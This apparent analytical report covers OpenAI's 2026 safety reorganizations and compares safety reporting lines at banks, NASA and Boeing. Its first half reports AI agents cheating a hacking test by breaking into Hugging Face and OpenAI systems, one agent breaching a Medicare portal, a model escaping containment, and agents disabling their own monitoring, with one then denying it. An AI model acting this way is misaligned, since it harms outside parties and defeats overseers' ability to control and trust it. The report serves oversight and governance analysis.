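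In July, some agents being tested on their hacking ability tried to cheat by looking for the answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, about 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An unreleased model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of the attack, though Sol agents also copied some private data. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

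OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from its account, except June 27 and July 7, which come from Not For Private Gain's review of the company's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff trace suspicious activity to the hacking test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
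| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests after making repairs |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports the attack |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

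OpenAI attributed the behavior partly to training. During one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and training reinforced the habit. The test made the behavior worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

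Weak safeguards let the behavior continue. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also admitted that the leaders handling the July 5 incident had not known about the message board or understood how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of both in May.

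OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) three days after the disclosure. Greg Brockman, whose organization had included the security teams since March, declined to answer reporters' questions about the attack during the review.

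### Safety moves under Mia Glaese

OpenAI was reorganizing safety again in the week the attack began. On July 10, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported on a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him on an interim basis.

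The change put two managers, Glaese and Chen, between the head of safety systems and Altman, instead of Chen alone.

Chen attributed the change to the pace of work. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired in a statement that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

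The pace had picked up. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 generally available the day before Wired's report, 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, and had reported that it showed worrying kinds of misbehavior compared with earlier models. But in his memo, Chen also effectively admitted that coordination between research and safety was still a problem after he had been in charge of both for more than three months.

Heidecke does not appear to have explained publicly why he left. Gizmodo, which joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, found no direct evidence that the company was using the reorganization as cover for cutting safety checks to release products faster.

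Three other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer:

- Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of Mission Alignment, announced his departure in the same week as Heidecke, after nine years at the company.
- Sandhini Agarwal left in July, according to Axios. She had led AI safety teams and, in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group.
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left less than a year after joining. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* described her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

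None of the four appears to have publicly blamed the March reorganization. Even so, OpenAI lost much of its experience in judging whether models were safe to release, just as it was releasing them more often.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team tracked catastrophic risks, and its leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February.

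OpenAI denied the report on August 18. A spokesperson told The Next Web (TNW), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its article.

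Both sides agree that OpenAI had divided responsibility for fields such as biology and cybersecurity among senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether specialists who work this way and share a boss are still a team. Engadget wrote of "staff cuts" in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), but TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not appear to have named another head of preparedness. If nobody has filled the post, Jain is the most junior manager whose job covers all the catastrophic risks, and also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. That would be a real change even if OpenAI is right that the team still exists.

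OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock listing. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products", repeating a criticism he made when he resigned. TNW suggested a more favorable interpretation, that experts who sit with the engineers may have more influence than a central team whose warnings go unread.

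### The August slowdown

OpenAI's strongest response to the summer's events was to slow its research. On August 7, it concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of such abilities. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

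On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also began requiring monitors for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. This makes the reporting line less important in an emergency, because staff do not have to wait for a decision from Chen, Brockman or Altman.

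These measures used a lot of compute at a company short of chips. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. That extra compute and the delays to research suggest that the slowdown was more than symbolic.

The pause was also short. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after flagging it as possibly Critical. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. The Preparedness Framework still contained no safeguards for Critical models, although the company had intended to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI now planned to revise the framework.

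Some experts thought the company should have stopped sooner. They told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the attack might themselves have crossed the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. The attack resembles the framework's description of Critical ability, since the models found and exploited unknown flaws without human help. It is less clear whether they met the whole definition, which refers to many well-defended critical systems.

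### More incidents, and three dismissals

On September 20, after Astra's release, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed to stop it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until October 1. The escape followed a month of work on containment, which suggests that the August measures were not enough.

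Other cases became public in the autumn. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

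By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The two cases are worrying because OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its main defenses.

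OpenAI also faced a dispute with its safety researchers. By October 1, it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused the company of punishing people for raising concerns.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside groups had been part of their jobs. By the researchers' account, Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because OpenAI's IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and had reported it within minutes. In the letter, they also warned that the dismissals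 had left former colleagues afraid to speak, though they did not present themselves as whistleblowers.

The letter also noted that the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring. Korbak had been studying why. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". GPT-5.5's reasoning had looked reasonably easy to monitor in April, so one of OpenAI's main safeguards may have become less reliable within months.

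### Assessors inside the company

On September 12, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. The company therefore kept working with METR, but it is unclear whether all four groups have the access that Altman promised.

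The outside assessors could make up for some of the independence the safety teams lost. An OpenAI employee who disagrees with Chen about a model depends on Chen for staff and compute, while an assessor from METR has a different employer. But the assessors cannot stop a release, and OpenAI helps decide what they examine.

### Did Altman return to safety?

Altman became more vocal about safety after the attack, but there is no public record that he resumed managing it. In August, he gave TIME interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes him as calling getting AI safety right "more important than any company's momentum". He also acknowledged missteps, but specified only ones in product direction and pretraining. Nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that he regretted handing over the safety teams.

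In September, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing development, ideally with other AI companies, though he expected some might refuse. The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026) described this as a notable change of tone. Days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, rather than business pressure, had to determine how fast the company moved.

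These statements are about how fast OpenAI should train and release models. Altman still had the final say on releases after March unless he had privately delegated it, so he could involve himself in the biggest safety questions without managing the people who test the models. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who ordered the August slowdown.

As of early December, the last publicly known reporting chain for safety runs from Jain through Glaese and Chen to Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without the word "interim", but the company does not appear to have announced a permanent appointment. Brockman probably still oversees security, since no later transfer is publicly known. He also answered for it in public. In early September, he and Thompson debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the attack (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview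 with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

OpenAI also regularly briefed its Safety and Security Committee on the restrictions it imposed after the attack. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

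### Did the March change contribute?

Blaming the March change for the Hugging Face attack would require evidence that someone made a worse decision, or received a warning later, because Altman no longer managed safety and security directly. Four of OpenAI's decisions could qualify: not using its monitors on the hacking tests, not acting on what a team saw in late May, letting the tests continue on June 27, and restarting them in July.

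The failure to act on the May warning is the most plausible candidate. One team had information that the leaders of the July security response lacked. If that team was in Chen's organization and the responders were in Brockman's, the warning had to pass between two organizations that Altman no longer managed directly.

But OpenAI has not published which part of the company either group belonged to. Altman also probably would not have heard about the message board under the old structure, because he ran a company with thousands of employees and the staff who saw the early signs did not recognize how serious they were. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns, who must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests a problem well below the chief executive.

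The timing fits the theory that the reorganization caused the problem, but is weak evidence for it. The first message appeared seven weeks after Altman's announcement, and most of the 19 published cases date from the following months. New and more capable models also arrived in that period, so the dates don't show whether the models or the reorganization were the cause. Not For Private Gain reports one OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that means before March, the reorganization cannot have started the problem. The July merger under Glaese came too late to explain the warnings that staff missed in May and June, although it may have distracted people in the week of the attack.

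More capable models and poor test conditions explain the agents' behavior better than the March change in oversight does. The agents that drove the attack were those using extremely large amounts of reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Chen already ran research before March, so his organization would probably have made the decisions about how to train these models anyway.

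Other companies had similar incidents without this reorganization. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems after staff mistakenly left them in environments that were not properly isolated. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's case the most serious. The other companies' incidents make it less likely that the March change was the root cause, but they do not explain why OpenAI missed warnings for almost two months.

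Anthropic was also slow to detect an incident. In July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

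## Does it matter to whom a safety team reports?

The reporting line probably matters, but less than who can stop a release and who pays for the safety work. No published study appears to test the change OpenAI made in March, when its safety staff began reporting to the chief research officer instead of the chief executive. The closest evidence comes from banks, NASA and Boeing, and gives little support to either arrangement.

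### Safety staff inside research

Training shapes much of a model's behavior, so the people running it are best placed to change that behavior. If an automatic grader gives full marks to a model that cheats on its coding tasks, a safety researcher who works with the training team can notice in the first days of a run and get the grader fixed. A separate department that receives the finished model can only ask for filters, more training or a delay, all of which get harder as the launch approaches. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since OpenAI traced it partly to a training run that had reinforced cheating.

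Mark Chen took this position in July, when he said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. OpenAI had already moved the Superalignment team's researchers into its main research group after the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. Several unnamed AI safety experts told The Information at the time that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The Information also wrote that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

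But safety staff can work beside researchers without having the same boss. A specialist can attend the training team's meetings every day while someone outside research decides the specialist's pay and promotion. The argument for integration therefore supports early access to models more than it supports the March reporting line. A shared boss mainly adds speed, because Chen can move people or compute from a new capability to a safety problem without negotiating with another executive.

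### The research chief's conflict of interest

A research chief does well when models improve quickly and come out on time, but part of a safety team's job is to find reasons to wait. If the team reports to the research chief, the person with the most to lose from a delay also controls the team's budget and decides whether a doubtful result deserves another week of testing. Early evidence of a problem is usually ambiguous, and someone who hopes to launch will tend to read it generously, even when acting in good faith.

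*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, on the blog aidatumpoint, similarly objected that the July merger of safety and research moved safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. Stephen Turcotte, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, stated the general principle that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

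A chief executive has much the same conflict of interest. Altman was raising money and preparing for a stock listing in March, so he had reasons to want Spud released quickly. He had to weigh lawsuits, regulators and OpenAI's reputation more directly than Chen did, which may have made him more cautious about some risks. But if conflict of interest is the main worry, the safety team needs a way to report to the board, and putting the team back under Altman would not provide one.

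### Evidence from banks

Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Executives and traders could earn large bonuses by taking risks that looked profitable for years and then caused enormous losses. Many banks had a chief risk officer to restrain them, but how much power that officer had varied from bank to bank.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) uses data on 372 US banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. For 85 of the larger banks, the data also include whether the risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. The paper compares shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for differences such as size, capital and type of business.

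| To whom the chief risk officer reported | Number of banks | Return during the crisis, compared with similar banks in the last row |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower |
| Neither | 72 | Baseline |

The average return across the 85 banks was −26%, so these differences are huge, and probably too large for the reporting line alone to explain. A bank that lets its risk officer go straight to the board is likely to be cautious in other ways too, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out. With only seven banks in one group and six in the other, one or two unusual banks could also change the result considerably.

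If the result applies to OpenAI, it is evidence against the arrangement before March, when Johannes Heidecke reported to the chief executive, as the risk officers did at the banks with the worst returns. The study supports a formal reporting line to the board, but no published account says OpenAI's head of safety had one before or after the change.

Banks with a board risk committee had higher returns only if the committee met often. In the same analysis, having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with a return about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet more than six times a year to offset the lower return, but the average committee met about four times. This is a reason to ask how much time the part-time members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can give to its work.

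Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the risk officer's standing more broadly. The 72 large bank holding companies in their sample held 78% of the US banking system's assets. They built an index from six measures, including whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. They measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

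Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%, so a 13% reduction would lower it to about 4.1%, a useful but modest effect. The main index leaves out the reporting line, but Ellul and Yerramilli got similar results with a version that included reporting to the board.

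They also found a sign that a bank's culture affects its risk management. The banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it any faster than other banks. A bank's attitude to risk may therefore determine both how much power it gives a risk officer and how much risk it takes.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave economists a better way to separate the effect of risk oversight from that of a bank's culture. It required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer reporting to both that committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with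 banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the risk officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

This study is the most convincing of the three on causation, but it tested only whether the post existed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether a risk officer reported to the chief executive and the committee in practice. Some banks may have created the post to satisfy regulators and given its holder no power. Together, the studies suggest that a new title or position does little by itself, but that a risk officer with real standing may do some good.

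### Who can stop a launch?

One view is that what matters is a safety team's authority, not its reporting line. A team that can veto a release does not need a sympathetic boss, but a team without a veto has to persuade whoever can stop the release, however senior its manager is. NASA's history is the best evidence for this view.

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress had NASA create separate safety offices, but they got part of their funding from the programs they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety chief who would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority across the agency. NASA created the post but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programs for money, which congressional auditors criticized in 1990.

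The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the funding problem had never been fixed. NASA's safety chief had had access to the agency's administrator for 17 years, but that was not enough to prevent the accident.

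The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority would be able to waive technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. In 2002, a task force had suggested a similar arrangement, in which a safety organization would hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch. The investigators agreed that an independent safety group should be able to halt preparations, though they did not think the three keys were a perfect solution.

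By this standard, the March reorganization changed little, because Heidecke could not veto a release under either boss. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a third key is its August rule that staff should pause a run after an unexplained serious alert, but that rule covers training and testing, not releases.

People with formal authority may be afraid to use it. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the mere glimmer of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. A tester whose manager wants the launch may hesitate to use a veto, so the reporting line affects how effective the veto is. The reporting line can also affect communication. The engineers who assessed the foam damage had the right expertise but little direct connection to the mission's managers, which the investigators considered the most important reason for the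 poor communication between the two groups.

The Columbia report is a detailed study of one organization, written after a disaster, so it cannot show how often similar structures work well. NASA's later experience also suggests caution about what a reorganization can achieve. The agency set up an independent engineering center, but a large piece of foam came off again when the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, according to btw.media.

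### The chief executive's attention

People who report directly to a chief executive get a regular share of the executive's limited time. They can mention a small worry in a weekly meeting, long before it is serious enough for a formal report. Other managers also notice who has this access and are slower to turn down that person's requests. Altman himself seemed to see the value of a chief executive's attention in May 2025, when he said he would give more of his to research, compute and safety.

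Boeing moved safety reporting closer to its chief executive and board in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. Its engineers had been reporting to managers within separate business units, such as commercial airplanes, according to FlightGlobal. In September, after a five-month review of the company, a board committee recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019). Boeing also created a safety organization under Beth Pasztor, who reported jointly to the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. By then, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had begun receiving detailed weekly reports on potential safety problems raised by ordinary engineers, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing aims to strengthen engineering oversight after panel review* (2019).

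Boeing therefore brought safety closer to its chief executive, while OpenAI moved it further away. Even so, Pasztor reported to the head of engineering, much as Heidecke reported to the head of research. The important difference is that Pasztor also reported to the board.

It is hard to tell how well Boeing's new structure worked, because the company made many changes at once and its announcements describe only what it intended to achieve. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, so the 2019 changes had not solved all of Boeing's safety problems. But investigators found that bolts had been missing, a production failure that a new reporting line for engineers would not necessarily prevent.

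Reporting to the chief executive also helps a safety team only if he gives it his attention. Altman was about to spend much of his time on financing and data centers. A chief executive who skips meetings may be worse for a safety team than a research chief who attends them. No public record shows how much time Altman or OpenAI's research chief spent on safety.

A visible appointment can even backfire. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks with chief risk officers held more of the riskiest derivatives. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers had come to see their job as maximizing profit for a given level of risk rather than preventing disaster. She also suggested that other managers relaxed because they thought someone else was handling the danger. The study cannot prove what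 those managers were thinking, but the same thing could happen at an AI company if researchers treat safety as a senior executive's responsibility.

### Security under the head of scaling

The security teams moved to Greg Brockman's Scaling group instead. Brockman was responsible for the computing systems that store and run OpenAI's models, so he could have protections built into new data centers from the start. His group was also separate from research, and in this respect security kept the independence that safety lost. When security staff needed to restrict what Chen's researchers could do with a dangerous model, they did not have to ask their own boss for permission to slow down his models.

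However, security competes with Scaling's main goal of making as much compute available as possible. Isolating a model can leave chips idle while staff move jobs to safer systems, and monitoring takes compute that Brockman has to find. He also took control of products in April, which gave him another reason to want fast releases.

The studies of banks and the Columbia report concern people who assess risks, not people who guard systems, so they do not settle this case. The most relevant lesson probably comes from NASA's trouble with communication. An agent that escapes from a test is both a research problem and a security problem, so the people who handle each need a quick way to share warnings.

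### Proposals and practice at AI companies

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, suggests that AI developers adopt a risk management structure that many other industries consider best practice. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create a risk and manage it in their daily work. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

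This structure can satisfy both sides of the argument about integration. The staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests can work within research, while different people judge whether the training worked. OpenAI put both kinds of work under Chen in March. Its Safety Advisory Group provides some of the challenge expected of a second line, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members. The outside assessors who arrived in November do some of an auditor's work, within a scope OpenAI helps set.

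Schuett expects the lines-of-defense model to close gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured the effect at an AI company. More lines of defense also mean more meetings and handoffs, and the people in each line may assume that another has caught the problem, as Pernell suspected they did in banks.

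OpenAI's two main competitors have made different choices, but neither fully separates safety from the people building the models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 put a "responsible scaling officer" in charge of carrying it out, and the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan and the chief executive decided together whether a model could be released, and had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Kaplan had a conflict of interest similar to Chen's, but unlike Heidecke, he had a formal role in the decision.

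Google DeepMind described a more divided system in April 2025. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility, led an internal review council. A separate council on AGI safety, under cofounder Shane Legg, made recommendations. An operations executive has less personal stake in a model's test scores than a research chief does, but still has an interest in releasing products. Both companies have since revised their safety policies, so some of these details may no longer apply in late 2026.

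### A finding one week before launch

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model next Thursday. A safety tester finds that, during long coding jobs, the model occasionally switches off the software that records its actions. The tester wants two more weeks to investigate. The researchers who trained the model think the test is faulty.

| | Before March 24 | After March 24 | After July 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
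| Who runs safety systems and hears first | Heidecke | Heidecke | Saachi Jain |
| Who hears next | Altman | Chen | Mia Glaese, then Chen |
| Who settles the dispute with the researchers | Altman | Chen | Glaese or Chen |
| Who makes the final decision on the launch | Altman or his delegate | Altman or his delegate | Altman or his delegate |
| Who can overrule that decision | The board | The board | The board |

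After March, Chen could settle the dispute himself, which could help or hurt the tester. If he took the finding seriously, he could assign researchers to the problem that afternoon and ask for a delay with the authority of both teams. But if he thought the test was faulty, Altman might never hear about the finding from a manager. Heidecke could still bypass Chen, but people are reluctant to do that to their boss.

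If each manager between the safety team and Altman had an 80% chance of passing on an ambiguous warning, he would hear of it 80% of the time under the oldest arrangement, 64% of the time after March and 51% of the time after July. The 80% figure is invented, but some warnings are likely to be lost at every step, especially when the evidence is unclear and the deadline is close.

OpenAI's formal procedure reduces the loss, because the Safety Advisory Group gives warnings a second route to Altman. If the group independently caught half of the warnings that managers dropped, Altman would hear of 90%, 82% and 76% of all warnings. But the group depends on reports from the same safety staff, so the two routes could fail together. A tester who has learned that Chen dislikes late surprises may describe a finding more mildly in reports through both routes.

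When a problem is found matters as much as whom the finder reports to. A safety researcher watching the training run might have noticed the same behavior a month earlier, when fixing it would not have delayed anything. Chen's structure may make early discovery more likely, but it also leaves a tester who finds the problem in the last week more dependent on Chen's judgment.
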